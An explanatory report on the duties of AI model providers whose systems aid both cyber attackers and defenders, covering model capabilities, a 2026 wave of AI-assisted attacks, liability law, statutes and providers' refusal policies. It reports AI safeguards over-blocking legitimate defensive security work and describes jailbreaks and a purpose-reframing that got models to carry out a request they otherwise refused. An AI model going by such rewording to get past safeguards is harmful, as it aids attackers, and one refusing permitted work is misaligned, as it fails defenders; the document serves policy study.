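# Duties of an AI Model Provider Whose System Serves Both Attackers and Defenders

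## Why one model serves both attackers and defenders

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, are good at computer security work. A company can use one to check its source code for mistakes or search its network records for signs of an intruder, and a criminal can use the same model to look for the same mistakes in that code. Tools with both legitimate and harmful uses are called dual use. A company that trains an AI model and sells or gives access to it is the model's provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the best-known providers.

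Providers accept that their models serve both attackers and defenders. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose member companies have each published a policy naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls the use of language models for security "inherently dual use", because finding a weakness is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. A provider's duties to people on either side of an attack depend a good deal on whether it can tell them apart, which it often cannot do.

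### One web server, three people

Some defensive security work requires an offensive step. A tester checking a company's web server looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or configuration that someone can use to break security. The tester must then prove that a flaw is real, because automated checks raise many false alarms and an engineer with a long queue of repairs wants a demonstration before changing a live service. That demonstration is a small exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage.

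Penetration testers are hired to attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Their contract lists the machines and dates covered and the methods the client has ruled out. Some testers belong to a red team, a group authorised to imitate real attackers against an organisation, so their work looks like a crime by design.

A bug-bounty hunter has no such contract. Many companies publish a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a flaw in certain listed systems and reports it privately. The hunter may never have spoken to the company before reporting the flaw. Good practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The most valuable find is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, and criminals also prize zero-days because no fix exists.

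A penetration tester, a bug bounty hunter and a criminal all need to learn what software a server runs, whether it has a weakness, and whether the weakness is real. They can ask an AI model these questions in exactly the same words. They differ in whether they are authorised, which is a fact outside the conversation. The tester has permission in a signed contract and the hunter has it on a company's web page, while the criminal has no permission from anyone.

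Asking customers whether they have permission doesn't settle much, because a criminal can paste a forged contract into the conversation just as a tester can paste a real one. The hunter's permission is public, so anybody can cite it. Identity verification, which means checking who a customer is before granting access (banks call it "know your customer"), helps more. Some providers use it to run access tiers, which are levels of permission that have their own entry requirements and relax some safeguards. But verifying a customer's identity doesn't show what they are authorised to do. A genuine tester at a real firm can still point the model at a server that the contract doesn't cover, by mistake or on purpose.

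The tester stops after proving the attack works and writes it up, while the criminal goes on to copy data or demand money. Requests at that later stage can reveal the criminal's purpose, but by then the model may already have given the help that mattered.

### What a provider can see and stop

Most customers use a hosted model, one that runs on computers belonging to the provider or a cloud partner. Every request travels there and every answer travels back, which gives the provider several things to work with:

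- **The account.** This covers the name and organisation the customer gave, where the connection comes from, and the account's history.
- **Payment.** A card or an invoice ties the account to someone whom a bank has probably checked, though criminals also pay with stolen cards.
- **Prompts and answers.** The provider can pass both through a safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those judged harmful. Attackers look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.
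- **Tool use.** A model working as an agent issues commands and reads the results, and both normally pass through the hosted service. This is often the best evidence available, since it can show which machine the customer is really aiming at, whatever the customer has said about it.
- **The power to cut access.** A provider can refuse one request, suspend one account or withdraw a model from everybody.

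A provider sees only part of how its model is used. Some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider keeps little or no record of their conversations. No provider sees what a customer does with code after copying it elsewhere. Some attackers also use several providers' models, and each provider may then see only part of the attack. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for Congress, describes a low-skilled attacker who in February 2026 used several commercial AI services in one widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords.

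Illicit resale makes users harder to identify. A reseller obtains accounts and sells strangers access to them, so the name and payment method on an account lead to the reseller or to a theft victim. The provider still receives the prompts and can close the account, which cuts off the buyer at least until they move to another one.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run it, and so gives up almost all control over how it is used. The maker cannot inspect accounts or screen prompts when people run the model on their own machines, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The maker's remaining choices come before publication, when it decides what to train into the model, how to test it and whether to release it.

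Once a model's weights are published, no one can recall the copies. ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing released in July 2026, illustrates this. It was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a count covering June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Researchers and red teams run some of these panels, so the figure is not a count of attackers. ARTEX is a tool built around a model, not a model itself, but published weights are also files and can be copied just as easily.

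### What the models can do

The clearest recent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks built for attack exercises. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range representing a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models did so without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and needed about five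 hours.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore show the capabilities that the safeguards keep from public users of the hosted product, which makes them a fair measure of how much depends on the provider's decisions.

Providers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and most define them by uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools. The Frontier Model Forum found two thresholds recurring across its members' policies, one for models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and another for models that carry out whole attacks unaided. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Meta's policy includes the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network protected by best practice. Zero Energy looks close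 to that description, with the major caveat that it is a simulation.

The Forum concedes that nobody has settled what "significant" uplift means and that the policies generally do not cover highly skilled, well-funded attackers. GAO reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's offensive or defensive abilities.

Defenders have also gained from AI. In early November Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. He credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had argued in September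 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake can try the next target.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

As late as September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, three NCSC officials reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Johnson recounts in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the effects on victims ranged from outages to the compromise of whole systems.

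The attackers were using what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are software built around an AI model. According to The Hacker News, a person supplies only the goal, and the software plans the work, carries out each stage and uses the results to decide what to try next. It can target many organisations at once. Developers originally wrote these frameworks for red teams. The framework drawing the most attention was ARTEX.

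*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw no new weaknesses in the attacks and thought the tools gave a typical attacker no fundamentally new ability. Officials still spoke of "an uplift in capability" because the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. The tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

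This fits awkwardly with the providers' alarm levels, which are designed to catch gifted novices, zero-days and fully automatic attacks. The harm in autumn came from old flaws, exploited in bulk with little effort. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat uplift that is small for each attacker but large across all of them. After this autumn, that question deserves more attention.

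The NCSC pointed to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" as the attackers' sources of AI. (An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model.) Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described the open models in use as older ones whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Stricter rules for a provider's honest customers would not have affected attacks that ran on open models. Requests sent through resellers still reached some provider's servers, so that provider might have been able to block them. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used each source, and it is unknown how much of the rise a provider could have stopped.

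American agencies reported the same pattern in December. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns running since at least October against organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It named no victims and announced no arrests, as Skinner noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). It published 102 internet addresses linked to the activity, according to Constantin in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). Such addresses are indicators of compromise, technical traces that defenders can use to recognise an attack. The Hacker News adds that people still chose the targets and oversaw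 the runs in the campaigns documented so far.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, about five times September's daily rate, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). It had received 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total is probably higher. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but the regulator's count does not separate AI-assisted attacks from others. The British and American agencies gave no totals. AI-assisted attacks seem to have risen sharply, but the available figures don't show by how much.

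### Who may have a claim on the provider

Defenders who are customers have the most obvious claim on the provider. They pay for a tool, and a model that refuses to prove a flaw exists is of limited use to a penetration tester. The provider's other customers, most of whom never ask about security, have a less obvious interest. Screening subjects them to lost privacy, mistaken suspensions and demands for identity papers, and thieves may steal and resell their accounts.

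Victims usually have no contract with the provider and may never learn that an AI model played a part. They would want a warning early enough to act on, and evidence after the attack. Software makers need private notice of flaws in their products, at a pace their engineers can handle. The public depends on the hospitals and government offices that attackers hit, and has some claim to know how often this happens. Providers partly meet that claim by publishing disruption reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped. Even successful defence can harm the public. Johnson writes that the rush to patch flaws found by AI appears to have contributed to the technology outages of November.

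One organisation can fall under several of these headings. A hospital, for example, may be both a paying customer and a victim. The claims also conflict. A victim who wants to see everything the attacker typed is asking for a customer's conversations. If the provider has mistaken a red team's exercise for a crime, that customer did nothing wrong.

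## What a provider is responsible for in law and ethics

Few of these claims would succeed in court today. The law requires less of providers than they have promised, and arguably they ought to do more than they have promised. For example, OpenAI said in a blog post on safety this year that it would tell the police whenever a user's chats point to an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In court, OpenAI maintains that it had no legal duty to do so. Even if it is right, it may still owe people what it promised.

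### When a supplier answers for a user's wrong

Secondary liability makes one person legally responsible for a wrong committed by another. American courts developed most of the rules for dual-use technology in copyright cases. Those rules are a sensible place to start because the largest providers are American companies.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for viewers who taped copyrighted television programmes on its Betamax recorder. A company may sell a product that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" even if it can guess that some buyers will break the law. The Court also noted that Sony's only contact with its users came when it sold them the recorder. The publisher of an open-weight model is in roughly that position, whereas the provider of a hosted model handles every request and can refuse further ones.

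*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned free file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films. The Court held that a distributor who promotes a product for illegal use is liable for what users then do, even if the product also has lawful uses. It relied on three kinds of evidence. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service already in legal trouble for the same thing. They had not tried to filter out copyrighted files. Their advertising revenue also rose with use of the software. The Court added in a footnote that a failure to filter would not be enough by itself.

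The closest precedent for cyberattacks is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. The companies knew that the group used their services, and the family alleged that they did too little about it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and it saw mostly "passive nonfeasance" by the companies. It found no duty for communications companies to cut off customers they know are using their services for crime.

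That last finding partly reflected how the family had argued its case. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the Court wrote that the claims "might have more purchase" if an independent tort duty had required the companies to act. It added that even such a duty would not turn distant inaction into knowing and substantial help. In 2025 the Court took the same approach to physical goods in Mexico's suit against American gun makers over weapons reaching its cartels. Just Security explains that the Court found Mexico had alleged indifference, which fell short of assistance.

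*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, goes furthest in protecting suppliers. Music companies had repeatedly notified the internet provider Cox that particular subscribers were pirating songs, and Cox kept many of them connected. A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court threw the verdict out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Contributory infringement now requires intent, which a plaintiff can prove only by showing that the supplier induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that a particular customer will infringe is not enough. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa writes that the majority seemingly rejected the older test of knowledge plus material contribution. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected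 that the majority had closed off common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting, that earlier cases had left open.

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make copyright suits against AI companies harder to win. But a company whose network has been broken into would probably sue under ordinary tort law, where *Taamneh* is the better guide. The facts of *Taamneh* don't fit an AI provider well. The social media companies in that case carried other people's messages, and nobody alleged that the attackers had planned the shooting on their platforms. An AI model writes the exploit itself and, when it runs as an agent, may also carry out much of the intrusion.

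In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court took its framework for measuring assistance from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). In that case, a burglar's partner who had kept the books for his stolen-goods business was liable for a killing the burglar committed during a break-in. The framework has six factors: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the relation between helper and wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. A hosted agent that works on a computer break-in for five hours counts against its provider on amount, presence and duration. State of mind is the provider's best defence, but courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The Supreme Court has not yet applied the framework to an AI system that carries out the wrongful act itself.

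Outside the United States the threshold can be lower. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer offence. Prosecutors have to prove belief about the particular supply, and a general awareness that criminals exist should not be enough. A supplier that joins in the intrusion is liable for its own act, regardless of these doctrines. An American court found the spyware maker NSO liable on that basis when WhatsApp sued it.

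### Negligence and the duty to warn

Negligence does not require intent. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Duty is the first difficulty for victims of cyberattacks, because American law generally imposes no duty to protect one stranger from another. It makes exceptions when the defendant created the danger or has a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim. The best-known special relationship comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

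OpenAI is now being sued over this point after a mass shooting. In June 2025 its misuse-detection systems flagged a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the company banned her account without telling the police (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). She opened a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people. Families of the victims sued in the United States, and their complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

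OpenAI replies that it has no "special duty to warn" of the kind a psychotherapist has. It also argues that ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company wants the cases heard in Canada, arguing in its filing that British Columbia's courts and jurors are "best suited" to assess questions of the province's own law and policy (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). Foreign victims of a cyberattack who sued in California could expect the same objection.

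A claim against a provider over a cyberattack would be stronger in one respect than a claim against a therapist, because a therapist often has to guess whom a patient means to hurt, while a provider whose model is acting as an agent may have the address of the victim's server in its logs. It would be weaker in another respect, because American courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, and most victims of hacking lose money, data or working time. The patients of a hospital whose systems went down would have an easier claim than the hospital.

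### Three providers

If an attacker presents each request as routine testing, no classifier objects, and the provider suspects nothing, secondary liability fails because the provider lacked knowledge. In a negligence case, the provider would argue that it could not have known what the user planned, as OpenAI does in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument is persuasive about one user but much less so about users in general, because the leading companies have published policies that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A court that accepted a duty of care would then ask whether the screening was reasonable for a company that had written such a policy. A provider with decent safeguards should usually win, but one that had never looked for misuse might not.

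Under *Taamneh* and *Cox*, a supplier does not become an accomplice merely by continuing to serve a known wrongdoer. An AI provider would still be rash to rely on that once its monitoring has flagged an account. Each later answer is new help, given knowingly, and if the customer pays by volume, the provider earns money from the attack. The lower court in *Cox* cleared the company of vicarious liability, a separate copyright doctrine for those who profit directly from infringement they could stop, partly because Cox charged a flat fee whatever subscribers did online. Many business customers of AI models instead pay for each unit of text.

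Closing the account removes most of this exposure, but a banned user can come back, as Tumbler Ridge shows. Under present American law, the provider probably doesn't also have to warn anyone unless it has taken on that task. Someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly if people relied on the undertaking or if it left them worse off. A published promise to notify the police could help a claimant, though it would be hard to prove that an unknown victim relied on it.

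A provider that sells a model trained to refuse less is in a different position. Penetration testers have good reason to want such a model, and *Sony* protects the sale of a product with substantial lawful uses, but under *Grokster* the marketing is decisive. Suppose two companies have identical models. One sells to testing firms whose identity it has checked, and the other advertises "no refusals" on forums where criminals trade stolen passwords. The second company looks much like Grokster because it seeks customers in a known market for illegal use, has removed the filter, and profits from volume.

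In negligence, even a careful seller is more exposed than the provider of an ordinary model, because it has chosen to remove a safeguard and can't easily describe itself as a bystander. A claimant might also invoke negligent entrustment, which can make someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. Checking customers is the obvious response to that risk, but it also changes the seller's legal position. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests that courts might treat banks more severely than social media platforms because banks know more about their customers. A provider that collects passports and contracts before opening a restricted tier becomes more like a bank in this respect.

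A provider may also be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive does not reduce the maker's liability when a third party's act contributed to the damage. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of personal data, so a hacked company cannot claim for its own losses. The claimant must also prove that the model was defective, which is difficult for a product sold openly for testing.

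### Whether looking for misuse creates liability

If knowledge makes a supplier culpable, a cautious lawyer might advise a provider not to look for misuse. That advice has some merit, because a claimant will first ask for any flag in the provider's internal database, and the most damaging allegation against OpenAI is that its own staff saw the danger.

The cases still favour companies that monitor for misuse. The defendants in *Taamneh* and *Cox* won even though they knew their services were being misused. Faegre Drinker notes that the Court in *Cox* pointed to the warnings, suspensions and terminations that followed the infringement notices. In *Grokster*, the absence of any filter counted against the companies. Negligence depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence, and it weakens as monitoring becomes normal in the industry. A company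 that monitors is mainly at risk if it finds misuse and does nothing.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects an online service from copyright claims if it adopts and reasonably applies a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor warned in *Cox* that the ruling leaves internet providers little reason to keep complying, since they no longer need the protection. AI providers have no equivalent protection for cyber misuse. A statute that protected companies that monitor, act on what they find and warn victims would remove most of the cautious lawyer's argument. Its conditions would have to be demanding, or companies could gain immunity just by having a well-written policy.

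Current law has the odd side effect of exposing a hosted provider to more liability than a publisher of open weights, which gave up control of its model on release. Liability for failing to monitor would not apply to the open models that some of this autumn's attackers used, and could push more customers towards them.

### What the statutes require

Three recent laws impose duties directly on developers of the largest models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's text closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers a year later.

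| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California | "Systemic risk" models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What must be reported | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
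| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of this autumn's misuse. Misuse counts only if harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. For a cyberattack to qualify, the model must also have carried it out without meaningful human oversight. In the campaigns documented so far, people chose the targets and supervised the runs. A provider could therefore discover that its model had helped break into the networks of dozens of town halls and not have to report it to the state.

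SB 53 has more effect by making developers' own promises binding. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if they do not follow it. Commitments that a company made voluntarily in 2024 may now be enforceable, which gives its lawyers a reason to word future ones more vaguely.

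The European rules are broader. They count serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property as serious incidents, even if the model contributed only indirectly. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed and Meta has declined to sign. The Code lists cyber offence among four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. It describes this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and scaling up attacks. Low-effort attacks on old flaws don't fit this description well, because they are large in scale but not sophisticated. Signatories must make an initial report within two days if their model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is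 involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

All three laws require the provider to report to public authorities, but none requires it to tell the victim. The time limit for reporting starts when the provider discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so a provider that investigates less will have less to report. The Code partly addresses this by committing signatories to look for serious incidents.

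The two state laws could still be pre-empted, or overridden by conflicting federal law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a law overriding either state law. Providers should treat both as binding until a court or Congress decides otherwise.

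### Foreseen harm and complicity

A provider could comply with all of this and still behave badly. Moral philosophers have three main ways of deciding whether someone shares the blame for a harm another person does, and each applies differently once the harm of refusing defenders is counted. The provider can also foresee that a tester who cannot get a working exploit may fail to persuade anyone to fix the flaw, and that a criminal may find it later.

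The oldest approach, the doctrine of double effect, separates harm that a person intends from harm that a person merely foresees. An act with a bad side effect may be permissible if the act is acceptable in itself, the person neither wants the harm nor uses it as a means, and the good is large enough to justify it. A provider selling a model for security work easily meets the conditions about intention, since its plans don't depend on attackers using the model. But a provider that refuses to serve defenders doesn't intend the resulting break-ins either. The doctrine condemns a company that wants criminals as customers, much as *Grokster* does. For other providers, the decision still depends on weighing benefits against harms, which was the original point of disagreement.

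Many people think that helping an attacker is worse than failing to help a defender, because the provider does the first and only allows the second. This intuition justifies some extra caution in doubtful cases, but it is weaker when the company has itself made attacks easier. Having increased the danger, the company can hardly treat helping the people exposed to it as a favour.

Theories of complicity concern how closely a helper is tied to a wrong. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own share made any difference. A true participant therefore could not excuse itself by pointing out that attackers have other models. But taking part requires intending to contribute to a joint project, and a provider making ordinary sales has no such intention. A reseller who knows that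 the buyers are criminals, and adapts the service to suit them, may well have it. Kutz's account convincingly identifies the worst actors, but it offers little guidance to an honest provider choosing between serving and refusing, because a provider that turns away a hospital's security tester is not taking part in an attack.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats blame for helping with a wrong as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributed, how voluntarily and knowingly the helper acted, and how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Roughly, the first three factors multiply, so a helper who neither knew nor should have known bears no blame for contributing, and a shared purpose adds to the blame. On this view, a flag on an account matters a great deal because it sharply increases the provider's knowledge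 while the other factors stay the same.

They also insist that complicity can be the right choice. One of their cases is the aid given in 1994 to Rwandan refugee camps, where the men who had organised the genocide controlled much of the food and medicine. Doctors who stayed were helping killers and saving refugees with the same supplies, and Médecins Sans Frontières split over whether to leave. A provider of a dual-use model faces a milder version of that choice. It can accept that it contributes to some attacks and still be justified in serving defenders, provided it keeps trying to reduce that contribution. This seems the most useful of the complicity theories here because it considers both the harm of withdrawing and the harm of contributing.

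The remaining argument bases responsibility on ability rather than blame. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) makes a strong version of it, that anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable importance ought to do so. Lawyers and economists have a related idea, that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. A provider can close an account in seconds, which no victim can do. The same reasoning obliges it to give defenders access to its best model, since no one else can. Other people who are able to prevent harm have duties too. Britain's cyber security agency judged that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen, so in many cases the owner of the unpatched server was at least as well placed as the provider to prevent the harm.

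Ability-based duties need a limit, or they would justify reading every customer's conversations in case something turned up. Singer's condition limits them because privacy is of comparable importance when suspicion is weak. Privacy weighs much less once the provider has good evidence that its model is inside a named organisation's network. Warning that organisation takes little effort and need not reveal who the customer is. If the intrusion turns out to be an authorised test, the usual harm is an awkward phone call and a spoiled exercise. A provider with such evidence ought to give the warning, even though no statute described here requires it.

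## Deciding which security requests to allow, block or reserve

A provider's model may already have helped someone break in by the time the provider can warn the victim. The provider makes most of its decisions earlier, when it receives a request and must answer it, refuse it, or reserve that kind of help for customers it has vetted.

Providers typically start from a written policy. According to Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, they then use human-written and generated examples based on that policy to train models to refuse or flag harmful requests. The model itself declines some requests, and safety classifiers block others.

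In practice, customers mostly encounter the classifiers. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with private weights on security tasks. Of the 5,614 refusals recorded, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to a weaker model. A filter can act before the model can refuse, so the figure doesn't show what the models would have done alone.

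OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's own filters. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model matches the answer against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through while a further check runs.

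### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic published a detailed account of how it decides which security requests to allow for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026. Its classifiers sort requests into four categories.

The prohibited category includes writing ransomware, sabotaging physical systems such as power and water supplies, and moving stolen data out of its owner's control. Anthropic prohibits these activities because they help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal, or could do very serious harm. It concedes that defenders regularly do some prohibited activities, such as evading detection tools. It prohibits them anyway because they are so harmful and so common in real attacks, which means red teams can't get help with some legitimate work.

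High-risk dual use covers penetration testing, developing exploits, and moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Security professionals do all of this daily, and Anthropic says their work differs from a criminal's in who does it and under what authorisation. A classifier can't establish either from a prompt, so Anthropic expects to block the category until it can better limit access to "known good actors". The category also includes bug bounties, even though a bounty hunter's permission is public.

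Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly reachable internet systems, testing encryption protocols for research, and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. People do these things more often for defence than for attack. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction" of them.

Benign use includes fixing a known flaw, analysing logs, and taking malware apart to see how it works. Anthropic sees little or no chance of abuse in these tasks, so it regards any block as probably a mistake.

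Anthropic tries to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", its term for discovering flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. It allows other vulnerability searches in principle, on the grounds that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws has long helped defenders more than attackers. It blocks automatic exploit generation in either case.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. They therefore block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic calls this band the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for the margin. Fewer harmful requests get through, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely, accepting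 that this would frustrate users. When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", as Fortune (2026) reported. Providers can change such settings after launch, and Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks many fewer harmless requests.

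### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI sets similar default limits. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can review and patch code for ordinary customers, but OpenAI said the model would refuse to write a proof of concept, a small demonstration exploit (Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026)). Only members of OpenAI's trusted access programme can use the model to chain several exploits or to do "scaled agentic vulnerability research", in which agents search for flaws in bulk.

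Anthropic limits vulnerability finding by how hard the flaw is to find, while OpenAI's published example limits it by how much searching the customer does. OpenAI's test is easier to apply because a provider can see the volume of work in its logs. Anthropic's test is more closely tied to potential damage, since finding one hard-to-find flaw can do more damage than finding many routine ones.

OpenAI's written policy forbids customers to compromise the security of a computer system, including through dual-use work done with malicious intent or beyond what the system's owner has authorised. A tester with a signed contract complies with that policy, but the default filters will usually still obstruct the work. The tester can apply for trusted access, which raises the share of proof-of-concept requests that Astra completes from about 2% to 92%. Even with trusted access, OpenAI prohibits creating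 malware, exfiltrating data, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting for accounts that its systems assess as higher risk. In that setting, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. This seems sensible, because an account's history is better evidence than a single prompt. OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

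Google's published rules describe misuse more generally. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives examples such as trying to generate content for dangerous or illegal activities and compromising the security of Google's services. According to the page, Google looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers. Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions* for AlphaEvolve, a Google tool that improves code automatically, is more specific and lists automated exploitation scripts under "malicious security research". The wording does not specify whether this restriction covers a tester who writes the same script for a client.

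A rule based on purpose is easy to defend and hard to enforce. Linder and colleagues show two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage, differing only in their opening words. Three frontier models refused one and carried out the other. The researchers propose ignoring the stated purpose and rating the technical content on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
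- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer demonstrates
- how far the answer would improve somebody's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

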